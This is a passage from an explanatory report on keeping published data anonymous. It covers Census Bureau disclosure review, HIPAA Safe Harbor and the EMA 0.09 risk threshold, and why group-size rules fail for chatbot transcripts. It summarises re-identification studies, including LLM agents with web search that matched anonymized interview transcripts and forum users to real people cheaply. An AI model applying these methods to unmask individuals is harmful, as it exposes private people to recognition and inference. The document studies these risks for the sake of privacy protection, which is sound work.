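Working Paper 22 advises agencies that they may publish the rule they use but should keep the value of p secret. A reader who knew that p was 10 could infer from a blank cell that the smaller firms together probably had less than a tenth of the leader's sales. Secrecy strengthens the protection but prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency applied its own rule. That may be acceptable for an agency with a strong internal review, but it would suit AI developers badly because outsiders have little reason yet to trust their internal reviews.

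### How a disclosure review board decides

From 1981 a panel at the Bureau checked microdata before release, but nobody did the same for tables. In the early 1990s a panel member found that census staff were about to publish tables for small areas that combined six characteristics, which came close to publishing individual records. At about the same time the Bureau's confidentiality researchers found that staff in the economic divisions were choosing by hand which cells to blank, and that different offices used different rules. McKenna, who later chaired the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, recalls that none of them wanted to change. Because of these problems, the Bureau replaced the panel in 1995 with the board, which was responsible for all its data products.

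In the process Wisniewski and Newman describe, a division that wants to publish data first prepares a request with help from its disclosure avoidance officer, a staff member trained in the rules. For a microdata file, the request includes a memo to the board's chair, the survey questionnaire, a list of variables and a detailed checklist. The checklist covers how small the geographic areas are, whether anyone could match the records to outside data, and what protection the team has already applied. The officer checks this work before it reaches the board.

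The board has nine members, most from the divisions that produce the data and the others representing research and policy. It can approve a request, approve it with changes or refuse it. Six members must be present, and six must agree on each decision. If the board asks for changes, the disclosure avoidance officer confirms that the team made them, completes a second checklist and signs off on the release. The division keeps a copy of the paperwork.

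The Bureau added that last signature because of a programming mistake. In 2010 the board ordered a small amount of random noise in one variable, but a programmer added noise that pushed the values systematically in one direction. Data users noticed the error, and the Bureau withdrew and corrected the file. The board's decision was sound, but nobody was responsible for checking that the division carried it out. The Bureau began recruiting disclosure avoidance officers the following year.

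When the board refuses, it gives its reasons and may suggest changes. The team can appeal to a committee of the Bureau's senior officials, whose decision is final. By 2002 there had been few appeals, and the committee had never reversed the board.

A board can do more than apply thresholds. In the 1990s the Bureau surveyed households about welfare and separately asked their members aged 12 to 17 about sex, alcohol and drugs, with a promise of confidentiality. Staff wanted to publish both files. The board saw that the files shared enough variables to be linked, so a parent, who already knew almost everything about the household, could recognize its record and then find the child's answers. A check of each file on its own could easily have missed this risk. The Bureau never published the adolescent file and made it available only in its secure research centers.

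Disclosure avoidance officers can approve certain routine tables without sending them to the board, but microdata always needs the board's approval. A company publishing thousands of cluster summaries would have to divide the work similarly and decide which summaries count as routine.

### The 2026 order on methods

The Census Bureau has never relied on minimum-size rules alone. In 1990 and 2000 it also swapped some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere, and for the 2020 census it added random noise under a formal limit on privacy loss. The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on June 4, bans noise in the Bureau's statistical products. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression as a last resort. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau counts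 swapping as noise, so it can no longer use swapping either.

The order returns the Bureau to the kind of rule this history began with, which relies on larger groups and more withheld figures. The Bureau acknowledges in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that this can reduce the detail published about small areas and small populations. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey, are delayed indefinitely. They also relay officials' warning that the last redistricting data published without noise came from the 1980 census, which had less detail on race and no count of people old enough to vote.

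The Department argues that accuracy should come first and that users find noise hard to understand. Critics at a statisticians' conference in August answered that ranking accuracy above detail is a policy choice, but that choosing the method is a technical decision for the agency's experts. They also objected that the order had skipped public comment and expert review. The critics have the better argument about the method. Once an official decides how much risk to accept, staff can look for the technique that gives the most useful data at that risk, but the order rules out some techniques in advance. Neither Title 13 nor the Bureau's reading of it changed, so the review board still has to prevent identification, but has fewer ways to do it.

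### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 also prohibits an outcome, by making it a crime for the national statistics authority or its staff to disclose personal information. Information counts as personal if it names someone, or if a reader can deduce who it concerns, either from the information alone or by combining it with other published information. The provision on combining information covers Sweeney's attack on the Massachusetts health records almost exactly. The act is weaker than Title 13 in that it has exceptions for court orders, criminal investigations and national security. The FBI's demand for American census forms in 1980, which the Census Bureau resisted, might have succeeded under the British act.

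In the United Kingdom, as in the United States, the minimum counts come from guidance. Under its "10-5 rule", the Office for National Statistics (ONS) withholds counts below ten and rounds the others to the nearest five. It has also protected census tables by making small random changes to cells, the kind of method the US Commerce Department now forbids. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) allows different solutions for different datasets, after a detailed assessment of the risk in each.

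Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, removes more detail from files that more people can use. Anyone can download its public use files, which have the least detail. Scientific use files keep more, and Eurostat gives them only to researchers at institutions it has recognized, for projects it has approved. Secure use files have only direct identifiers removed, so researchers must work on them in a controlled setting, and staff check the results before researchers can take them out. National statistics offices supply much of this data, and each must agree to the use of its own.

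These tiers solve a problem that a single threshold can't, because a file detailed enough for studying rare occupations is too detailed to publish. American agencies have a similar arrangement in their research data centers, where the adolescent survey file went. The 2018 law goes further by directing the budget office to set standards for how sensitive each dataset is and how accessible it should be. Hart notes that the draft rule was due in August 2026. An AI developer could likewise publish coarse counts and let vetted researchers study finer material under supervision. It would then need rules for the supervision as well as for the published counts.

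### Holding the data, employing the staff and publishing the result

These arrangements worked because the agency held the data, employed the people who handled it and published the result itself. Eurostat is the closest to an exception, but the national office that collected the data still has a veto.

Because the Bureau held the original data, it could test its own releases. In a re-identification test, staff link a protected file to outside data, then check the matches against the original names. McKenna calls this check vital because a person who is unique in a sample often isn't unique in the population. An outsider with only the published file, like Cohen with the edX data, has to estimate how many matches are correct. The Bureau also held all its releases, so it could compare a new table with earlier ones.

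After the 1958 economic census, the Federal Trade Commission demanded the copies that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept of its own census forms. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the census confidentiality law did not cover copies in a company's possession. The Census Bureau feared that firms would stop answering frankly, and Congress amended Title 13 to protect those copies too.

Because the Census Bureau employed its own staff, someone inside it had both the authority and the duty to refuse to hand over records. In August 1980, four FBI agents investigating payroll fraud arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant for completed questionnaires. An employee alerted superiors and tried to persuade the agents that their warrant did not override the census law. The Bureau's director eventually reached the head of the FBI, and they agreed to keep the forms in a room with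 two locks, with each agency holding one key. Only census staff entered the room. They reinterviewed the households and wrote a report that listed the discrepancies without revealing anyone's answers.

The Bureau extended the same controls to outside researchers, who take the same oath as staff and work in secure rooms on computers with no internet connection. Its *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) require a review before any output, including notes and computer programs, leaves the room.

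OpenAI and Anthropic already meet all three parts of this condition, since they hold their users' conversations, employ the staff who study them and publish the results. Either could set up a board like the Bureau's within months. Anthropic took a step in that direction with its August review, in which employees read every summary before its partners saw any. The main thing missing is a statute like the Bureau's. The Bureau's board, staff and senior officials all work under a criminal law that limits them to statistical uses, whereas a developer's reviewers would work under a company policy, and the company uses some of the same conversations to improve its products. Independence is a smaller difference, since the Bureau's own senior officials hear appeals from its board.

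The people who wrote the Bureau's rules also applied them, so the Bureau could keep p secret, let a board weigh unusual cases and adjust a threshold for a single file. A government that wants many separate organizations to follow a release standard can't put a trained officer in each one. It has to write rules they can apply without its help, and it needs a way to check whether they did.

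## How health regulators turned identification risk into numbers

The closest precedent for a release standard imposed on private companies is the Privacy Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule binds health care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors who handle records for them. Since 2003 it has specified what these organizations must do to a medical record before they can share it freely.

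### The dispute over Governor Weld's record

Sweeney's use of the Cambridge voter list to identify Governor Weld's hospital record influenced the drafting more than any other case. In its 1999 proposal, HHS took Sweeney's figures to mean that birth date and full postal code would identify 97% of the people in such a file "with certainty".

*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) disputed that the match was certain. Weld was the only man on the voter list with his birth date and ZIP code, but the list covered only 55% of the city's residents, and a man missing from it could have shared both. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. With 150 men it is 66%, so Barth-Jones put the chance of a wrong match at about one in three.

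That overstates the doubt, because the list had already shown that no other registered man matched, so only an unregistered man could have made the match wrong. Barth-Jones estimated that 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same was true of men aged 50, there were about 60 unregistered men who could have shared Weld's birthday, and the chance that none did is about 85%. A match that is 85% likely to be right could still do a patient serious harm.

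Barth-Jones argues more convincingly that Weld was an unusual case. On May 18, 1996, the governor collapsed on stage while receiving an honorary degree. Television stations replayed the footage, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the insurance file could have found his record from those details, without a voter list. An attacker looking for an ordinary state employee would not have known whether that person had been in the hospital.

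Sweeney replies, in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination of details, not only demographic ones, can link a de-identified file to an identified one. The press coverage of Weld's collapse fits that description. His case therefore illustrates the danger for anyone whose illness or accident other people know about, though it is a poor guide to how often voter lists identify people.

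Estimates of how many Americans a voter list could expose also vary. *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy* (Barth-Jones, 2016) lists three published figures, 87%, 63% and 28%, for the share of the population with a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, birth date and sex. Even 28% would be far too high for a file that anyone can download, and HHS decided that no published record should contain all three details.

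### Safe Harbor

The Privacy Rule treats a record as de-identified if it does not identify anyone and the organization has no reasonable basis to believe that it could. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes the two ways to meet this test. The Privacy Rule no longer applies to a record de-identified in either way, so the organization may publish it or pass it on.

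Under Safe Harbor, the organization removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Most point directly to one person, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Two, dates and places, are quasi-identifiers. The organization must reduce dates to the year and group everyone over 89 as "90 or older". It must also remove every place smaller than a state, except that it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise, the digits become 000. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

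Suppose Ruth, the Nebraska vet, finally sees a neurologist about her hand, and the hospital wants to publish her record.

| Detail | Hospital's file | After Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth's full name | Removed |
| Birth date | March 9, 1968 | 1968 |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| State | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| ZIP code | 69210 | 000 |
| Occupation | Large-animal vet | Large-animal vet |
| Visit | September 14, 2026 | 2026 |
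| Complaint | Tremor in right hand | Tremor in right hand |

Safe Harbor protects someone like Weld well. Barth-Jones calculated that in a file meeting the standard, Weld would be among about 7,300 men of the same age in the three-digit ZIP code area 021, which covers much of Boston and has 1.25 million people.

It does much less for Ruth. Her three-digit area, 692, is one of 17 on HHS's list of areas with 20,000 people or fewer, so her ZIP code becomes 000. But 692 is the only Nebraska area on the list, so a reader who sees "Nebraska" beside "000" knows she lives there. Perhaps a hundred women her age live in that area, and only one of them treats cattle.

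The hospital might still have to remove her occupation, because the catch-all covers any characteristic that distinguishes a person. HHS gives the example of a patient listed as the current president of a state university. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS says a hospital would fail this condition if it knew that a patient's unusually large multiple birth had been in the news. The same reasoning would cover Weld's collapse. The hospital would have to judge whether "large-animal vet" is distinctive enough, although HHS intended Safe Harbor to require very little judgment. In commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS called the method "simple" and "definitive".

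HHS defines actual knowledge narrowly, as clear and direct awareness that the data could identify someone. Having read studies of re-identification does not count. This protects small clinics from having to anticipate every attack, but it also discourages hospitals from testing their own files, because they may lose their legal protection if a test shows that someone could be identified.

### Where the 20,000 floor came from

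The 1999 proposal would have allowed no location smaller than a state. Researchers who study how disease varies from place to place objected, and HHS looked for a smaller unit. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) traces how HHS arrived at 20,000 people.

HHS began with the Census Bureau's population floor of 100,000 for microdata. At that floor, about 7.3% of records in the 1990 files were unique on standard census variables. HHS then used two simulation studies to see whether the floor could be lower. One found that when a file contains only six demographic variables, raising the population above about 20,000 does little more to reduce the share of unique records. In the other, 25% of records were unique in a population of 25,000 when the file had nine variables, and removing occupation cut the share to 10%.

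HHS chose 20,000 because it expected files to contain few demographic variables after organizations removed the 18 identifiers. But Safe Harbor doesn't limit the number of remaining variables. Sex, ethnicity, exact age up to 89 and any demographic detail not on the list may stay in the file, and the second study shows how much a single extra column can matter. Hospitals may therefore lawfully apply a floor that is reasonable for a file with six variables to a file with sixty.

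Krzyzanowski and Manson object that the rule is too strict for mapping. By 2020 the average three-digit area had 397,372 people, nearly four times the Census Bureau's minimum, and only 13 areas fell below 20,000. In one study they cite, planners who used three-digit areas to distribute respirators in a pandemic would have sent too many to some communities and too few to others. Some researchers have assumed that they may combine five-digit ZIP codes until they reach 20,000 people, which would give finer maps. Krzyzanowski and Manson conclude that this breaks the rule, because the combination reveals more than the first three digits.

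### What attacks on Safe Harbor data found

In 2011, the HHS office that promotes health information technology commissioned the most realistic test, asking a team of statisticians to try to identify patients in Safe Harbor data. The team took about 15,000 records of Hispanic patients admitted to one hospital system between 2004 and 2009 and tried to match them with a commercial database, which was more expensive than a voter list and presumably better. The hospital system checked the suspected matches against the patients' real names and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records. Even with the most cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know, the team put the risk below 0.22%, or about 33 patients.

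The check against real names makes this much stronger evidence than a count of unique records. But the test covered one ethnic group in one hospital system and one kind of attack, so it shows only that a stranger with a commercial database would mostly fail, not how likely a client is to recognize Ruth.

National estimates are similarly low. Sweeney testified in 2007 that 0.04% of Americans have a unique combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. Benitez and Malin estimated in 2010 that between 0.01% and 0.25% of residents were vulnerable to a voter-list attack, depending on the state, and that identifying each person would cost from nothing to $17,000.

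These percentages are small, but 0.04% of about 330 million people is more than 130,000. People who are very old or live in thinly populated areas are the most likely to be unique on these details. Barth-Jones considers the risk comparable to being struck by lightning, but accepts that an attacker with personal knowledge could assemble a nearly complete list of a small or isolated population. Ruth's clients and neighbors already have that knowledge.

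All these figures also assume that the attacker starts from demographic details. *Risks to Patient Privacy* reports that researchers re-identified patients in statewide hospital data from Maine and Vermont. Each state decides how to protect such files, and most follow some version of Safe Harbor. HHS's method has therefore become a model for releases well beyond those the Privacy Rule covers, including files that contain the diagnoses, procedures and charges for every hospital stay.

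### Expert Determination and the missing number

An organization that wants to keep more detail than Safe Harbor allows can use Expert Determination. A person with appropriate knowledge of accepted statistical and scientific methods must find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or together with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results.

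HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate. The expert may come from statistics, mathematics or another science, and may have learned through work rather than study. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the Privacy Rule and can penalize those who break it. It does not approve experts in advance, but it would look at an expert's training and experience if it investigated a release.

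HHS also declined to define "very small" as a number or to set a minimum group size, because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can obtain. For example, a voter list is free in North Carolina but costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same hospital file could be riskier in North Carolina. A file that is safe with a research team that has signed a data use agreement might be unsafe on a public website.

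An expert checks whether each detail stays the same over time (as a birth date does and a blood sugar reading does not), whether it appears in a source that also gives names, and whether it distinguishes one person from others. When the expert can't find out how many people in the region share a set of details, HHS suggests assuming that the region has no more of them than the file does. If a file contains one 25-year-old man from a region that has five, an expert who doesn't know about the other four should treat him as unique and might recommend deleting his record. The expert must also check that nobody could identify a patient by combining the file with other releases, as a colleague did with Tom, the electrician.

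Barth-Jones also argues against a universal minimum because the changes needed to reach it can distort the relationships among variables in ways that later analysts don't notice. Wrong conclusions from distorted medical data can harm patients too.

Both arguments against a fixed number are sound, but without one, each expert is free to set the standard. One could accept groups of five and another insist on twenty, and each could call the remaining risk very small. The rule also sets no expiry date for a determination, although voter lists, commercial databases and the tools for searching them change. Some experts limit their approval to a fixed period anyway. Krzyzanowski and Manson report that organizations seldom use expert determination, because the requirements are unclear and the expert carries so much of the responsibility. Most prefer Safe Harbor's list.

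### The 0.09 threshold

European and Canadian medicines regulators recommended a numerical limit on identification risk. A company applying to sell a drug in the European Union submits reports of its clinical trials to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Under Policy 0070, EMA publishes those reports so that outside researchers can examine the evidence, but the company must anonymize them first.

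EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2016) advised companies to keep the probability of re-identification at or below 0.09. It called this level conservative and consistent with a report by the US Institute of Medicine and with precedents for publishing health data. Companies could choose another threshold if they justified it.

EMA measures the risk for one participant as 1 divided by the number of participants who share the same quasi-identifiers. To satisfy the threshold, the group size n must therefore satisfy

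1/n ≤ 0.09, so n ≥ 11.1.

The smallest group that meets the 0.09 threshold has 12 members, with a risk of 0.083. A group of 11 just misses it, with a risk of 0.0909, but many people read the threshold as a minimum of 11 because 0.0909 rounds to 0.09. The agency's guidance adds to the confusion by loosely describing k-anonymity as grouping a participant with at least k others, while Sweeney's definition requires only k − 1 others.

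At least one company applied the stricter reading. According to EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, the reports on Alprolix, a drug for a rare disease, withheld the median, minimum and maximum for any subgroup of 11 or fewer people, so the smallest subgroup with published values had 12. Requiring 12 people instead of 11 hardly affects anyone's safety, but a mandatory standard should state the minimum as a whole number to avoid disputes over rounding.

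The looser reading matches the rule for Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older and disabled people. Medicare's administrators bar researchers who use its data from publishing any cell that counts between 1 and 10 people, so the smallest nonzero count they can publish is 11. Under this rule, only the zeros in the earlier table of ten chatbot users could be published.

The European threshold of 0.09 applies to the participant at greatest risk, not to the average. Suppose a trial has 100 participants, with 96 in eight groups of 12 and the other four in a group of their own. The average risk is the number of groups divided by the number of people, 9/100 or 0.09, so a company that reported the average would pass. But each person in the small group has a risk of 0.25, so under the maximum the company has to merge or coarsen that group. EMA recommends the maximum for public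 releases because anyone can download the file and look for the person who is easiest to identify.

Health Canada runs a similar scheme, and its *Guidance document on Public Release of Clinical Information* tells manufacturers how to prepare their documents. Health Canada and EMA share a reporting form, and EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) state that both regulators encourage the 0.09 threshold. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat takes an approach closer to that of HHS. Its *Privacy Implementation Notice 2020-03* (2020), which advises federal departments, sets no mandatory minimum because no single cell size suits every release.

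The strictness of a 0.09 threshold depends on the population the company chooses for measuring the risk. The form allows it to count only participants in the trial, participants in similar trials, or all patients in a region. Suppose three women in a trial match on age, country and weight, and 40 women in similar trials match on the same details. The risk is 1/3 if measured within the trial, so the file fails, but 1/40, or 0.025, if measured across similar trials, so the file passes. The second figure is right for a stranger who doesn't know which trial a woman joined, but a colleague who drove her to the appointments may well know, and should be able to narrow the search to three women.

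The threshold also limits only the risk of re-identification, so a group of 12 people who all had the same side effect would pass. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness would rule out such a group, but EMA's guidance discourages them because they also limit what researchers can legitimately infer about the drug.

### What each rule asks of the regulator

HHS did most of the work on Safe Harbor at the start, when it chose the identifiers and the population floor. An inspector with no training in statistics can now open a file and see whether it contains birth dates or five-digit ZIP codes. The drawback is that the list becomes outdated. HHS's guidance still prints the 17 small areas from the 2000 census, although it tells organizations to use newer data where they exist. The floor of 20,000 still depends on the assumption that few other variables remain. HHS would have to reopen the rule to change the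 identifiers or the floor, and Krzyzanowski and Manson describe researchers who are still waiting for that.

Expert Determination requires little work from the regulator until something goes wrong. The organization keeps the expert's analysis and gives it to the Office for Civil Rights only on request, so nobody in government normally sees it before the release. To challenge the analysis afterward, the office needs its own specialists, who have no agreed number to hold the expert to. AI developers would find this arrangement comfortable because it resembles what they do now. It would improve on current practice by adding a written analysis that an investigator could demand, but the public would not see it.

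EMA takes on more work. It checks each set of reports before publication, then publishes the company's account of how it anonymized them, so critics can examine the method as well as the data. It can do this partly because it handles few cases. Even so, companies often ignored the recommended number. In most of the early reports, the company described the risk as low, medium or high without calculating it. Parexel, a firm that runs trials for drug companies, noted that only one of the 11 procedures EMA published in 2021 used a quantitative approach. EMA had encouraged companies to calculate the risk since 2016, so encouragement alone achieved very little.

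The agency has since tightened the process. According to ICON's *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024), the agency relaunched the policy in September 2023 and planned to extend it in 2025 to all new marketing applications, including refused and withdrawn ones. On the 2024 form, a company reports the risk before and after anonymization, must justify any qualitative method as a deviation, and must attest that the form is accurate. EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) lists the form as mandatory. A company can still choose another threshold, but it must now justify the choice in a public document.

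Case narratives, the passages in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient, have been harder to handle. EMA analyzed a set of nine early cases and found that seven had the narratives blacked out entirely. The 2024 instructions forbid this, because the narratives often contain the best evidence about a drug's side effects. HHS's guidance requires hospitals to remove listed identifiers from free text when they are recognizable as identifiers, but allows a phrase such as "Newark, NJ" to stay if nobody can tell what it refers to. HHS acknowledges that a doctor's account of a patient's history and way of life can readily identify the patient, but offers no way to calculate how likely that is.

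## Why group-size rules fail on conversation transcripts

A chatbot transcript resembles the case narratives that drug companies blacked out, except that the person it describes wrote much of it, usually without expecting strangers to read it. A group-size rule needs a list of details to match people on. HHS could write its list because hospitals record much the same facts about every patient, but chatbot users mention whatever seems relevant at the time.

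In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) sorted the personal details in 1.24 million user-donated ChatGPT messages. Of the messages that contained personal information, a quarter concerned a job or education, and almost a fifth concerned habits and lifestyle. Only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender, so a group-size rule built on the usual columns, such as age and gender, would miss most of what people revealed.

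The same detail can also be worded in many ways. "I'm the only cattle vet in the county" and "nobody else out here will pull a calf" give a reader much the same information but share almost no words. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason consistent quasi-identifiers are hard to define for text.

### A transcript with the names removed

Suppose Ruth, the Nebraska vet, sends a chatbot the message below, and the company publishes it after software deletes every name, place and date.

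> My right hand shakes when it's resting. The nearest neurologist is two hours away, and I can't take a day off during calving because nobody else out here treats cattle. I took this practice over from my father-in-law, and my daughter joined me last year. She's been doing the C-sections since my hand got bad. I've told the ranchers it's my shoulder. I want to sell before they find out. What should I ask the neurologist, and do I have to tell a buyer?

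The message contains no age, county or ZIP code, but any rancher who uses the practice would recognize it and learn that the story about the shoulder was untrue.

A company with a minimum group size of three would need two more transcripts that match this one. If every detail counts, no other transcript will match, and the rule forbids publication. The company could instead generalize the text to "a self-employed person in a rural area has a health problem and wants to sell a family business". Other users probably fit that description, but a researcher could no longer see that Ruth lives two hours from a neurologist or that she is hiding her illness from her clients. The result is a cluster summary, which the company could have published without releasing any transcript. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) describes the same dilemma for text in general, where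 deleting private details either leaves too much behind or removes nearly everything.

A less drastic approach is to estimate how many people in the world fit the details, and to publish if the number is large enough. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, built a method that multiplies a population n by the probability p that one of its members has all the details:

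k = n × p.

A language model works out which details depend on one another and estimates how common each one is. For Ruth, with invented figures, suppose that 4,000 American vets treat mostly cattle. One in four of them is the only one in the area, and one in three of those works at least two hours from a neurologist. One in ten of the remaining vets took over from a father-in-law, and one in ten of those works with a daughter. The estimate is

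4,000 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/10 ≈ 3.

Each fraction applies only to the vets left after the previous step, because the details are related. A vet who inherited a practice, for example, is probably more likely than other vets to have a child working in it. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) gives this dependence as one reason k is hard to estimate for free text.

With a minimum of three, the company could call the transcript safe. If one vet in thirty has a tremor, counting that detail too would lower the estimate to about 0.1, and Ruth would probably be the only match. But the tremor is the secret a rancher would learn from the transcript, so he wouldn't search by it. He doesn't need a national estimate either, because he knows only one vet who took over from her father-in-law. The right details to count depend on who reads the transcript, and the company can't know that in advance.

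The estimates are also rough. Zheng, Das and their colleagues tested the method on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which annotators had worked out the number of matching people. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of five of that number, and 73% of estimates were. An estimate of ten would therefore count as correct when the true number was two. This is accurate enough for the method's purpose, which is to warn people before they post, but a release rule needs precision when the numbers are small.

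### Finding the people behind transcripts

Outsiders can sometimes trace published transcripts to the people interviewed. In the Anthropic Interviewer dataset, which Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude asked each of the 125 scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 transcripts that mentioned a published work and had a language model with web search look for it. The model rated seven matches as very likely. Li checked them by hand and accepted six, which is a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. Some of the works were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search to those authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

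In several cases the scientist revealed little at first, and the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together pointed to one project. The project in the seventh transcript was probably still under review at a journal, but Li found earlier papers with largely the same authors. Anyone can repeat the search when the new paper appears, so a check before release can't show that a transcript will stay anonymous.

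In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own search agent on 33 of the scientists' transcripts. The agent named 11 people. The team judged nine of the names correct, a precision of 82%, and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them. Neither Li nor this team had the participants' real names, so both counts of correct names are based on human judgment.

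Lermen and colleagues could check their answers in another test, which used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, removed names, account handles and web addresses, and gave the summary to the agent. It identified 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. The team acknowledges that people who publicly link to their profiles are easier to find than most anonymous users. The success rate is therefore probably lower for people like Ruth, but the agent could still find her.

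The same team measured how much protection a large crowd gives by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the attack found 68% of the matches at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it found 55%. An older method, adapted from the attack on Netflix's movie ratings, found 0.1% in the main test. Sweeney's groups protect their members because the members look alike, so a crowd of people who each write about different things offers much less protection. Longer records also helped the attacker. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two communities, the attack linked 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

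### Inferring what the publisher deleted

A model can also infer the kinds of detail a publisher has deleted, without identifying anyone. Zaman and Garimella obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They removed every message in which a filter detected users describing their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's age, gender and country from the remaining messages.

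They scored the results with F1, which combines how often the model's answers were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Fact | Always guessing the commonest answer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age band | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The language model could typically infer a person's country and gender from the first 5% of their history. Brazilians revealed their country by writing in Portuguese, which makes the country result less surprising. For age, a conventional statistical classifier scored 0.48, almost as high as the language model.

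Knowing only that someone is a woman in India doesn't identify her, but gender and country are quasi-identifiers, and a reader with a free model can partly restore them after a publisher removes them. Similarly, a reader of Ruth's message could guess that she is at least in her late forties, because her daughter is old enough to be a vet.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, so it correctly identified only half of the women. It placed about half of the Pakistani users elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain, and it didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A wrong inference can still harm someone if an advertiser or employer acts on it, and a minimum group size doesn't prevent that.

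### Whether consent answers the objection

Li reported the results to Anthropic the day after the dataset came out and suggested taking it down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a company spokesperson said that Anthropic follows rigorous procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

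Anthropic's reply does answer the charge that it published people's words without permission. People who talk to a journalist on the record agree to appear in print under their own names. A rule that required five people behind every published transcript would stop them, even when they understood the consequences and wanted to speak.

It is less clear that the participants understood. Claude told the general workers it interviewed to "rest assured that anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Li quotes that line only from the general workers' script and notes that Anthropic had not disclosed the full consent process, so the scientists may have heard something different. The advice to leave out identifying information was also hard for scientists to follow, because the interview began by asking them to describe their research.

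People give consent before they know what they will say. Li told Northeastern that an AI interviewer can lead people to gradually reveal a lot without noticing. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, similarly found that in longer ordinary chats, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter of the conversation. People also cannot consent on behalf of others. Some of the scientists criticized colleagues, and Ruth's message discusses her daughter's work.

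*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), one of the two best-known public collections of chatbot conversations, gathered just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Users had to accept an agreement and then click "OK" on a separate statement that their data might be "published or shared". This is clearer than most online consent. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that free access may have attracted people with low incomes or from countries where ChatGPT is banned, who would have given up more by refusing.

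The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), relied for consent on the terms of use of a website where people could try 25 models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personal identifiers and released the rest as raw text. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that the license forbids users of the data to try to identify anyone, infer sensitive personal facts or pass on copies. WildChat got clearer consent but has looser terms. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) notes that a later version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, has an open license, of a kind that mainly requires users to credit the source.

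WildChat's users may also have agreed to more than they realized. Zhao and colleagues replaced each internet address with a fixed code, gave locations no more precisely than the state, and wrote that it was "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". They also acknowledged that researchers could use the codes to link one person's conversations. Later researchers did, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes linking chats even across different addresses when they seemed to come from the same person. That project did not try to identify anyone, but linking produces the long records that made people easier to identify in the Reddit experiment.

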